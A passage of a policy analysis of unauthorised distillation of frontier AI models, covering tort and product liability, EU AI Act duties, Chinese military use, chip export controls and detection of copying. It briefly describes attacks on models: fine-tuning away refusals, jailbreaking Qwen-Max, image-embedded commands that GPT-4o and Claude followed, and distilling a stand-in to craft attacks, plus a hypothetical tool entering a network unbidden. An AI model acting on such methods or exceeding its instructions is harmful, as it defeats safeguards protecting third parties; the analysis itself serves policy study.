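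The networks again had no human defenders, and AISI warned that success there doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended company. It is also unclear how much K3.1 Pro added to what was already available. On Moonshot's in-house hacking test, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, while K3.1 Pro scored 81%.

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in November, a lag of about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. AISI says the gap has "broadly held" since July. It values the gap mainly as warning time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone else has a model that can exploit them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to gain the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

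The timing doesn't show that copying narrowed the gap, because the distillation campaigns were already under way during 2025, when the gap was still six to ten months. AISI hasn't tried to explain the change.

Still, the lag is a sensible measure of the harm from copying. If copying saved Moonshot two months, hackers got a model like K3.1 Pro two months sooner, and hospitals and small firms had two months less to fix their software. Copying would have added no further danger once Moonshot or anyone else could have released an equally capable model without it. Nobody has estimated how much time copying actually saved. The four-version experiment would be a good place to start, because it would show how much extra training a developer needs to make up for the missing answers.

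## Who is liable for harm done with a copied model

If a copied model helps someone attack a hospital, the people who get hurt will want compensation, and they may have several parties to sue. Take an invented example:

- A distiller trains a student on a closed model's answers and releases the weights.
- A modifier fine-tunes the student until it stops refusing requests, then uploads the new version.
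- A host, which runs a public download site, distributes that version.
- A software company builds a security-testing tool on it and sells subscriptions to firms that want to check their own networks.
- A customer uses the tool to shut down a clinic's computers. A drug pump stops, which injures a patient.

The customer has committed a crime and is liable for the injury, but the patient may never find the customer, or the customer may have no money. The patient would then consider suing the other four, and perhaps the developer of the original closed model. No court in the United States or Europe is publicly known to have decided such a claim over a distilled or open-weight model.

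### Negligence

Most American claims would be for negligence, which is carelessness that injures someone. The patient must prove that the defendant had a duty to act with reasonable care, failed to do so, and thereby caused actual harm (*A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, which *Unsettled Law* (2024) applies to AI developers. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution for which

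B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the software company could check every customer's identity for $200,000 a year, and that this would remove a 2% yearly chance of a $20 million injury. Multiplying P by L gives $400,000, which is more than the checks cost, so skipping them would be negligent. Nobody can estimate P this well for a new model, so a jury would rely mostly on expert witnesses and on what other companies do.

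*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. (A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract.) Negligence covers physical injury well, but it covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. The patient therefore has a better claim than a business that lost a week's income because the clinic was closed.

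### When the customer's crime breaks the chain

The patient has to show that the injury wouldn't have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and that the carelessness and the injury are closely enough connected for the defendant to be responsible. A deliberate crime by someone else often breaks that connection, but usually not if the risk of such a crime was the reason the conduct was careless. A landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock can be liable when an intruder attacks a tenant, because the lock was there to keep intruders out.

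Courts have reached different results when a criminal used something the defendant had sold. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected their claim because the bombers' crime had broken the chain of causation. *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003) involved an online information broker that sold a woman's work address to a man who went there and killed her. New Hampshire's Supreme Court held that the broker owed her a duty of care because stalking was a foreseeable result of selling such information to a stranger.

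The bombers had to obtain other materials, build the bomb and deliver it, whereas the stalker needed little more than the address. An AI tool that only explains how networks work is closer to the ammonium nitrate, but the defence based on the customer's crime should weaken as models become able to carry out most of an attack by themselves, because that makes them closer to the address.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that a developer could argue that a user who jailbreaks its model breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. That argument would help a developer whose model's refusals usually work, but not the software company in the example, because its tool had no refusals for the customer to get around.

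Several pending suits raise the same issue about closed models. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A woman injured in the shooting has sued separately (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*). Another suit alleges that ChatGPT wrote a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for killing her husband (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

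OpenAI ran the model in all these cases and could have monitored the conversations. A ruling against OpenAI would help the patient sue the software company, which also serves its customers directly. It would help less against the distiller, who could not see what the customer asked.

### The parties under American negligence law

| Party | Duty to the patient | Foreseeability | Causation | Best defence |
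|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Likely | High, since it sells a hacking tool | Close, apart from the crime | It screened its customers |
| Host | Doubtful | Depends on what it knew about the file | Weak if other sites had it | Immunity for other people's content |
| Modifier | Likely | High, since refusals exist to prevent such harm | Fairly close | Equally unrestricted models were available |
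| Distiller | Arguable | High, since people routinely remove refusals | Depends on uplift over other open models | The modifier and customer acted independently |
| Original developer | Doubtful | Moderate | Remote | It didn't make or release the copy |

The patient's best claim is against the software company. It chose a model that did not refuse harmful requests, decided who could use it, and took money from the attacker. Its terms of use probably banned attacks on other people's networks, but the patient never agreed to them, so they would help the company only as evidence that it took care. That evidence would be weak if the company did nothing to enforce the terms.

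The host can rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that no similar American law protects software in general. Courts have not decided whether weights uploaded by a user count as that user's content. If they do count, a site that only stores the file should be protected. A host that runs the model for customers has a weaker argument, because its own computers produce the answers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that governments encourage hosts to adopt guidance for the developers who get models through them. A jury could then compare a host's conduct with that guidance.

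The person who modified the model removed the protection that might have stopped the attack, but may be anonymous. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) considered a similar case, in which a terrorist causes a pandemic with help from a "Spicy" model, tuned to answer dangerous questions. It concluded that the unknown person who tuned the model would be liable and that the original developer probably would not. It called this result unreasonable, given how easily people can tune even very large models.

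That conclusion may understate the distiller's liability under American law. A company that releases weights in 2026 knows that others will remove the model's refusals, so it can hardly claim that the modification was unforeseeable. But a jury would also have to consider how the release benefits researchers and honest businesses. The distiller's best evidence would be a test, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, showing that even an altered version added little to what other open models could do.

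How the distiller got its training data should matter much less. Opening thousands of false accounts may have wronged Anthropic, but it didn't make the student model any more dangerous to the patient than if the distiller had had permission to use the answers.

### Product liability in the United States

In a product liability claim, the patient has to show that a commercial seller supplied a defective product and that the defect caused the injury. Some of these claims don't require proof of carelessness. A design is typically defective if the seller could reasonably have made it safer or, in some states, if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect.

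Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will rule on the question in that case. An essay in Lawfare argues that courts should treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale.

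Even if courts agree, the patient could probably bring a product liability claim only against the software company. Ramakrishnan expects that product liability won't cover many open-weight releases, because it generally applies to commercial sale or distribution. If a court did apply it to the distiller, the distiller would argue that the modifier had substantially changed the product after its release. That is a good defence in many states, though in some states the patient could reply that the change was foreseeable.

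The claim would be easier if the customer had been honest. Suppose a dentist used the tool to test the dental practice's own network, and the tool accessed the clinic's network without being told to. No crime would break the chain of causation, and the patient could argue that the tool had malfunctioned. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let juries infer negligence from a clear malfunction alone, as juries can already infer a defect in some product cases.

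### Liability for leaving a model easy to copy

Someone harmed by a copied model could argue that the original developer should have made copying harder. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence can cover a failure to secure a model against "theft or misappropriation". Two Californian cases help to show when someone must guard against theft. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the state's Supreme Court held that a driver who left the key in her car was not liable when a thief drove it into a motorcyclist. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, it held that a company could be liable for leaving bulldozers unlocked overnight, after some young men started one and couldn't stop it. Bulldozers are more dangerous than cars in untrained hands, and they attract curious people.

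The patient would compare a frontier model to the bulldozer. The patient could argue that the harm was foreseeable by quoting Anthropic's public warning that copied models can spread dangerous capabilities without safeguards. Some precautions, such as checking who is behind a large account, cost little compared with the harm they might prevent.

The developer has a stronger defense in a distillation case than in one where its weights were stolen. A stolen model is the developer's own product, like the bulldozer, while a student is a different model that somebody else built, partly by training it on the first model's answers. Several people then made their own decisions before the patient was hurt. The patient would also have to prove that the student could not have carried out the attack without the copied answers, and nobody has measured how much such answers add to the hacking ability of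 any of the Chinese models.

The developer can also argue that the distiller deceived it, and that the only sure way to prevent distillation is to stop selling access to the model, which would hurt millions of honest users. Ramakrishnan also worries that tort liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. If Anthropic's warnings became the main evidence against it, other companies would publish less about copying.

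On balance, a claim against the original developer is plausible if the weights were stolen but weak if the model was distilled. A distillation claim would be strongest against a developer that noticed accounts collecting large numbers of working exploits and kept serving them because they paid. Even then, a jury would have to decide how many account checks are enough. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to this kind of regulation by lawsuit, because judges and juries without particular expertise would write the first real standards for frontier AI.

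### American statutes and bills

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would let people sue AI developers under product liability principles. It would also treat a company that substantially modifies an AI system as its developer, and require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive court papers. Those provisions could help the patient sue both the software company and a distiller in Beijing. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

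Another option is to offer companies immunity in return for audits and disclosure. This is one of three approaches set out in ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025). If the software company qualified, the public would know more about its tool, but the patient might have nobody left to sue.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would matter most if the tool had entered the clinic's network without being directed to. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Most of the other state liability laws and bills that Ramakrishnan lists concern companion chatbots, particularly those used by children.

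California and New York also require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither law lets the patient sue for a violation. The version New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computing power to train it cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's.

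### The EU's new product liability rules

The patient's position would be quite different in Europe. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Moonshot released Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro before that date, so the 1985 directive probably still governs them. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers software. A new tool built on K3 and first sold in 2027 would come under the new directive.

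The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly makes software a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. Only individuals can claim compensation, so the patient could claim but the clinic could not. Liability doesn't depend on fault, but the patient must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Courts must presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it had to disclose. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption.

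A third party's act doesn't reduce a company's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. The directive's example is a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product. That example fits the maker of the drug pump better than the software company, because the weakness was in the pump. To recover damages from the software company, the patient would have to show that a hacking tool with no refusals or customer checks lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider "reasonably foreseeable use", but the directive's explanatory recitals describe this as lawful behaviour and excusable misuse. The software company therefore has a serious defence, because an attack on a clinic is neither lawful nor excusable.

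The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and gives the result away would probably be exempt. A company that releases weights to win customers for its paid API probably would not be, because the directive covers free products supplied in the course of business. If the software company builds an exempt model into its tool, the company is itself liable for the model's defects.

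Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. The distiller can normally escape liability by proving that the defect arose after release, and it would argue that the student still had its refusals when it was released. But it loses this defence if the modification was within its "control", which includes modifications that it authorised. Because an open-source licence lets anyone modify the model, the patient could argue that the distiller authorised the removal of the refusals, although this rule was probably meant for approved repairs and upgrades. The distiller might also argue that bare weights are information, which isn't a product under the directive. Courts have yet to rule on either argument.

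The host is unlikely to be liable. A distributor is liable only if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request. The same rule applies to an online platform only if it lets consumers buy from traders and appears to be the seller or to control the seller. The original developer is even less likely to be liable, because the student model isn't its product.

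### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates developers and gives the patient no right to damages. A breach of the Act could still help the patient's claim, because courts must presume a defect if a product violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. The European Commission has also been able to impose fines over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

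The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who has these duties. They don't bind courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The company that puts the model on the EU market is its provider, even if that company is based in China, but a site that merely hosts the file is not.

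Providers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those that release a model free of charge under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties. They must still publish the summary, and the Commission's template for it has them list the models that generated any synthetic data, so a provider that completed it honestly would have to name the model it copied.

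The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the security duty includes protection against unauthorised access, release or theft. This clearly covers stolen weights, but it is uncertain whether the developer of a closed model must also stop people from distilling it, since distillation doesn't copy the weights.

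A modifier becomes a provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For many language models, training compute in FLOP is about 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens. A student model with 100 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens to remove its refusals would take 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one part in 200,000 of the original compute. The modifier would need to train on nearly 7 trillion tokens to exceed the Commission's threshold.

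The modifier in the example would therefore have no duties as a provider, even though it did more than anyone else in the chain to make the model dangerous. The Commission could still argue that removing the refusals significantly changed the systemic risk, since the compute test is only an indication. But its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Someone who fine-tunes an existing open model on Claude's answers would usually avoid these duties too, because the Commission would compare the compute used for fine-tuning with the compute used to train the open model.

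The compute a teacher uses to generate synthetic data, including answers the distiller throws away, counts towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold unless the data is publicly accessible (case 5). The much larger amount used to train the teacher doesn't count. Generating text takes about 2 operations per weight for each token. If the teacher used 200 billion weights for each token, the estimated 288 billion tokens that Alibaba collected would have taken about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or just over 1% of the threshold. Copied answers would therefore rarely decide whether a model poses systemic risk. A distiller would also struggle to calculate the compute accurately, because it doesn't know the size of a closed teacher.

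## Military use and the effect on export controls

US officials and think tanks make two security arguments that don't depend on criminals misusing open models. The first is that abilities copied from Claude or GPT reach the Chinese armed forces and security services. Lawsuits and fines may change how a company behaves, but they won't stop an army from running a copied model on its own servers. The second is that copying weakens export controls on advanced chips, because querying these models gives Chinese developers some of the capability they would otherwise need the chips to build.

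### From commercial models to military networks

In October 2026, SCSP, a Washington think tank, described how copied models can reach military users. A Chinese developer sends requests through a reseller that hides their origin, trains its own model on the answers and releases the weights, which a state body can then download. SCSP presents this as the general mechanism and does not claim to have traced every step for every model. It found documented state use and research involving DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot.

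Most of the public evidence consists of procurement notices, in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes what it wants to buy. By October 2025, Reuters had seen a dozen notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several more from the joint House report of November 2026.

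| Date | Models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Z.AI's GLM | Local use on a military office network |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Development work for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents on a network with no internet access |
| July 2, 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
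| July 10, 2026 | DeepSeek | "Intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber training range |

These notices show demand but do not establish use, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The May document was only a request for comments, though it shows more direct military interest in Kimi and MiniMax than SCSP had found. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, gives an example closer to use. It says that PLA Unit 61716, which handles psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek.

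The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Z.AI's headquarters several times, most recently in August. They inferred from this, with "moderate confidence", that the unit has a line of communication to Z.AI, but they did not say what the visitors talked about.

The best evidence of copying and the best evidence of military demand mostly concern different companies. DeepSeek dominates the notices Reuters saw, but Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to it, compared with 13 million to MiniMax, which hardly appears in the military records. Alibaba is the best candidate for a link between copying and military use, because Anthropic attributed the most exchanges to it and several notices name its Qwen models. But nobody has publicly shown that a military user got a particular ability from Qwen that Alibaba had copied from Claude.

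### Military researchers who copied American models

Some Chinese military researchers have copied American models themselves instead of relying on a commercial developer to do it. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them supplied by the Jamestown Foundation, a US research group. The Reuters report, carried by MyJoyOnline, describes a 2025 paper from PLA Unit 96941, whose researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could do the same job entirely inside military networks. In another paper, researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media.

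*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung 2026) is Jamestown's own account of the papers. The PLA unit reported no significant difference in quality between the two models' summaries. These cases are better evidence of military copying than the procurement notices, because the researchers name the teacher model and the purpose. But they involve small models with narrow tasks, and GPT-3.5 was already about three years old. Cheung says such papers take a year or two to appear, so they show the minimum Chinese researchers can now do.

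The number of papers is a poor measure of copying from American companies. Some describe ordinary distillation, such as shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and Reuters does not mention an American teacher model in those cases. Cheung presents one paper as an attempt to hide copying, though according to its title it is about planting a backdoor in federated learning, a method in which several parties train one model together. The endnote for the Claude case cites a paper on attacks against models in military command systems, while a paper on classifying text with limited hardware, which looks like the right one, is cited for a different claim.

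### What an army gains from a copy

Suppose the PLA can choose between two equally capable open-weight models, one of which was trained partly on Claude's answers. For most purposes the choice makes no difference. Because both models have open weights, the PLA can run either one on an isolated network and fine-tune it on secret documents, and no foreign company can see its requests or cut off its access. Copying helps the PLA only if it makes a good model available sooner or more cheaply, or if no model made without copying is as good.

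Open models from American companies have the same advantages. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on Llama, the model that Meta released for anyone to download.

A copy could help an adversary attack the original model, because the two may respond to unusual inputs in the same way. Wildeford and Bearman cite reports that US forces used Claude, as part of Palantir's Maven system, in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro and later in strikes on Iran. An adversary with a close copy of Claude could privately look for inputs that mislead the copy, then try them on the original. Cheung describes a related experiment, in which researchers from two PLA universities and an undisclosed PLA unit distilled several models into a stand-in and built tools to attack it.

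But someone who can get a false account can usually attack the original model directly, without a copy. Researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and reported that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude followed them. A copy would be most useful for preparing an attack without the American developer noticing, or for preparing one against a military version that outsiders can't query. No published case shows the PLA using a copy of Claude in this way.

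### The distillation cascade

In Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute warns of a "distillation cascade", in which one laboratory's open release spreads what it copied to others. Suppose Alibaba trains Qwen partly on Claude's answers and releases the weights. Another Chinese company then trains its own model on Qwen's answers, and a defence contractor builds a command system on that model. Neither the second company nor the contractor has sent Anthropic a request, so closing Alibaba's accounts would not affect them.

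Developers do build on each other's open models in this way. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that people had posted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face by March 2026. Lambert expects developers to use open models as teachers more often, because the best are now very strong and may be easier to distil from. Wildeford and Bearman cite a February 2026 analysis which found Russian military developers adapting Qwen and DeepSeek for use in Ukraine, on isolated networks. Sanctions make it hard for Russia to build frontier models, so it probably gains more from Chinese open models than China's own army does.

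It is much less clear how much of Claude's ability is passed on at each step. Suppose 20% of Qwen's coding ability came from Claude, and another company's model got 30% of its coding ability from Qwen. Only 6% of that model's coding ability would then come from Claude. Abilities don't divide up this neatly, but most of what spreads from a release like Qwen is probably Alibaba's own work, which would have spread in the same way if Alibaba had never copied anything.

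The cascade also makes copying harder to prove. Cheung cites a test by Chinese researchers in which Qwen-Max, once jailbroken, identified itself as Claude. If developers increasingly train on each other's open models, a model that gives this answer may have learned it from another model trained on Claude rather than from Claude directly.

### Copying and chip controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China mainly to preserve its lead in computing power. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (Khawam, Just Security, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at 74% and China's at 14%. Khawam argues that distillation undercuts the controls "at the software layer". Anthropic agrees, but also says that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, and that restricting chips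 therefore limits distillation too.

The claims that copying gets around the chip controls and that the controls prevent copying can both be true if copied answers make each chip more productive. If copying makes Chinese chips 25% more productive, the American advantage in effective computing power falls from about 5.3 to 1 (74 divided by 14) to about 4.2 to 1 (74 divided by 17.5), which weakens the controls. But each chip the controls keep out of China then deprives Chinese developers of 1.25 chips' worth of progress instead of one, so the controls also do more damage than before.

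The claims conflict if copied answers help a developer just as much no matter how few chips it has. Copying would still weaken export controls, but the controls would not limit copying.

Collecting and training on millions of answers doesn't take many chips by a large developer's standards, which is awkward for Anthropic. The American company's own servers generate the answers. According to DeepSeek's report on V3, pretraining took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, training on the estimated 288 billion tokens that Alibaba collected from Claude would take about 52,000 chip-hours, or roughly a day on the 2,048 Nvidia chips that DeepSeek used. Even if fine-tuning were five times less efficient, it would take less than a week.

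Anthropic's claim is more convincing if it refers to everything a developer has to do besides copying outputs. Training on Claude's answers alone can't turn a weak model into a frontier model, and a developer needs a great many chips to pretrain a strong one, improve it by reinforcement learning and serve it to customers. CNAS makes this more careful argument, saying that chip controls limit the computing power available to "absorb" copied outputs and deploy the resulting models. The delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is consistent with this argument, since Reuters' source expected the new chip rule to cause a longer delay than the safeguards against distillation.

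Both claims can therefore hold for a model the size of Kimi K3. They don't both hold for a small model like the one from PLA Unit 96941, which a few processors could probably train and run. Chip controls protect least against the kind of copying for which there is direct evidence of a military purpose.

Anthropic also argues that people wrongly see rapid Chinese progress as evidence that chip controls have failed, when that progress depends "in significant part" on copying. This is possible, but it makes the case for the controls hard to disprove, because supporters can credit the controls when Chinese models fall behind and blame copying when they catch up. Smuggled chips could also explain some of the progress. Khawam reports that a senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. A fair test would be a period in which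 Chinese developers had little access to either American models or new chips. If they still kept pace, that would be strong evidence that the controls weren't preserving the American lead.

### How many months matter

According to Khawam, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Nobody knows how much longer the lag would have been without copying, and CNAS estimates that the training runs needed to find out would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

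In hacking, how much a shorter lead matters depends on how long defenders need to fix flaws. If copying cut the American lead from seven months to five, defenders who started when the American model appeared would have two fewer months before attackers got an equally good open model.

| Time defenders need | Exposed with a seven-month lead | Exposed with a five-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None |
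| 6 months | None | 1 month |
| 12 months | 5 months | 7 months |

Copying makes no difference to a company that can fix its software in three months. It does the most harm to hospitals, power companies and others that are slow to replace old systems, because it lengthens a period of exposure they would have faced anyway.

The House Homeland Security Committee says that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. It cites Z.AI's newest open model, which an American developer said in September could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That would be serious, but a five-month gap is only one month shorter than the assumed lead. The committee argues more convincingly that a six-month lead was not necessarily safe to begin with.

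For most of the uses in the PLA's notices, getting a model a couple of months sooner would hardly matter. An army that wants help with medical records can use last year's model, and a command system may take years to buy and install. *Red Lines*, a study of seven Chinese developers, recommends judging the danger by what Chinese systems can do rather than by how far behind they are. That is sensible for military use, because soldiers don't need the best model if an older one can do the job. It also makes copying less important, since an ability is still dangerous if China develops it two months later without copying.

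A short delay could matter much more if AI begins to speed up its own development. Wildeford and Bearman argue that a country that closes the gap by copying would start that process from a stronger position. The American frontier has risen about 14 points a year on Epoch's capability index, or a little over 2 points every two months. If AI tripled the pace of research, the frontier would rise 7 points in two months, more than the latest gap between Fable and Kimi K3. But Chinese developers can only copy models they can query. An American company that used its best model only for its own research would keep the lead that model gave it, unless someone stole the weights.

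### Progress without copying

Several people who want action against copying accept that it doesn't explain most Chinese progress. Cheung writes that copying's role in China's AI industry is "not decisive", and Khawam concedes that the public record doesn't show how central it is to any particular developer. According to USCC, Chinese developers have created important designs and training methods that are now industry standards. Beren doesn't think that stopping distillation would hamper them greatly.

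A shortage of chips makes it harder to innovate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of computing power, developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models. Developers with less computing power can try to replicate this work, and they can do much of that lawfully by reading published papers or studying open models. If American officials call all replication theft, they will overestimate how much of it they can stop.

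Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai say Washington has extended an old story about stolen intellectual property to distillation to prepare for new controls and sanctions. The Chinese side has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is reasonable to worry that officials will explain every Chinese advance as copying. Wildeford and Bearman worry instead that copying could lead the United States to overestimate Chinese developers. They compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. But if officials attribute too much of China's progress to copying, they may expect that progress to stall when the copying stops, and plan for a lead that they won't have.

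Chinese open models are also useful to American companies. Airbnb told the House committees that it ran customised Qwen models on servers in the United States for customer support. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies in the investigation also used Chinese models for coding and taking inventory. Companies in allied countries have a further reason to want these models, because nobody can switch off a model that a company has already downloaded. When the US government restricted Fable and Mythos in June 2026, Anthropic switched both off worldwide for nearly three weeks.

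The House committees fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models, as happened with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to replace. They note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Such restrictions could leave American companies without future versions, though they could keep running the ones they have. The PLA could keep running its copies too, so an American ban on Qwen would deprive Airbnb of a useful model without taking it away from the Chinese military.

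## Measures to prevent unauthorised copying

Nobody can recall a copied model once an army has downloaded it, so American developers are trying to make the next copy harder to produce. They check who their customers are, look for accounts that act together, and hide their models' reasoning. US agencies also want them to alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers. These measures protect the developers' sales directly, but they protect the public only if copied answers would have made the next open model more dangerous or brought it out sooner. They can't stop anyone from training on answers that are already public (case 5) or on another company's open-weight model.

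### Checking customers and finding linked accounts

Identity checks are meant to prevent false accounts (case 3). In February 2026 Anthropic said it had tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. The checks mainly burden honest students, researchers and small firms, who may have to submit documents and wait for approval. They would also strengthen an unauthorised-access claim against a copier who used somebody else's identity documents.

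A reseller may be a real company with genuine documents, so developers also look for accounts that behave alike. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for a careful data analysis with complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to compare what customers use with what they pay for. They also advise watching for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, although an honest start-up might do this on the day it launches a product.

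Detection has not worked well enough to prevent large campaigns. The largest, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, began two months after Anthropic announced its improved detection and lasted six weeks.

Stricter detection would catch more copiers, but honest customers far outnumber them, so even a small error rate affects many people. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts (an invented figure), of which 24,000 are fraudulent (roughly the number Anthropic reported in February), and a detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts, or 21,600. The table shows how many honest accounts it would also flag.

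| Share of honest accounts wrongly flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Honest share of all flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 498,800 | 96% |
| 1% | 99,760 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 9,976 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 998 | 4% |

Even if the detector wrongly flags only one honest customer in a thousand, almost a third of flagged accounts belong to honest customers. The harm to these customers depends on how the developer responds. A request for proof of identity is a nuisance, but closing the account of a firm whose product runs on Claude could put the firm out of business.

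Developers can reduce these mistakes by checking twice. To block jailbreaks, Anthropic built a filter that uses little compute to screen every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate filter. The first filter can be wrong often because it doesn't refuse anyone. If a developer used the same design against copying, the first filter might flag 5% of honest accounts, and the second might then clear 98% of those while confirming 95% of the real copiers passed to it. The developer would wrongly flag 9,976 honest accounts and catch 20,520 fraudulent ones. That is nearly as good as the detector in the third row, but the developer would have to examine about 520,000 accounts closely.

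### Hidden reasoning and Anthropic's October changes

Hiding the reasoning trace keeps the most useful training text from copiers (case 2), but they can still collect final answers, finished code and grades. Honest users also lose a way to find out where an answer went wrong, which matters to an engineer who has to trace a mistake in a calculation.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) announced that copiers were harvesting about 90 to 99% less data because of new methods. Anthropic gave security as one of its reasons for the methods, and said that Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) had distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. If so, the American companies' filters were less effective at keeping hacking skill out of copiers' data than Kimi K3's weak exploit scores suggested.

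Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains one of the restrictions. When a program holds a long conversation with Claude through the API, it receives Claude's reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with each new message so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. The API now checks that the reasoning comes back with the conversation that produced it, and returns an error if anything earlier has changed. On several models, the reasoning can be used only by the account that produced it or a linked account, which makes harvested conversations less useful after Anthropic bans an account.

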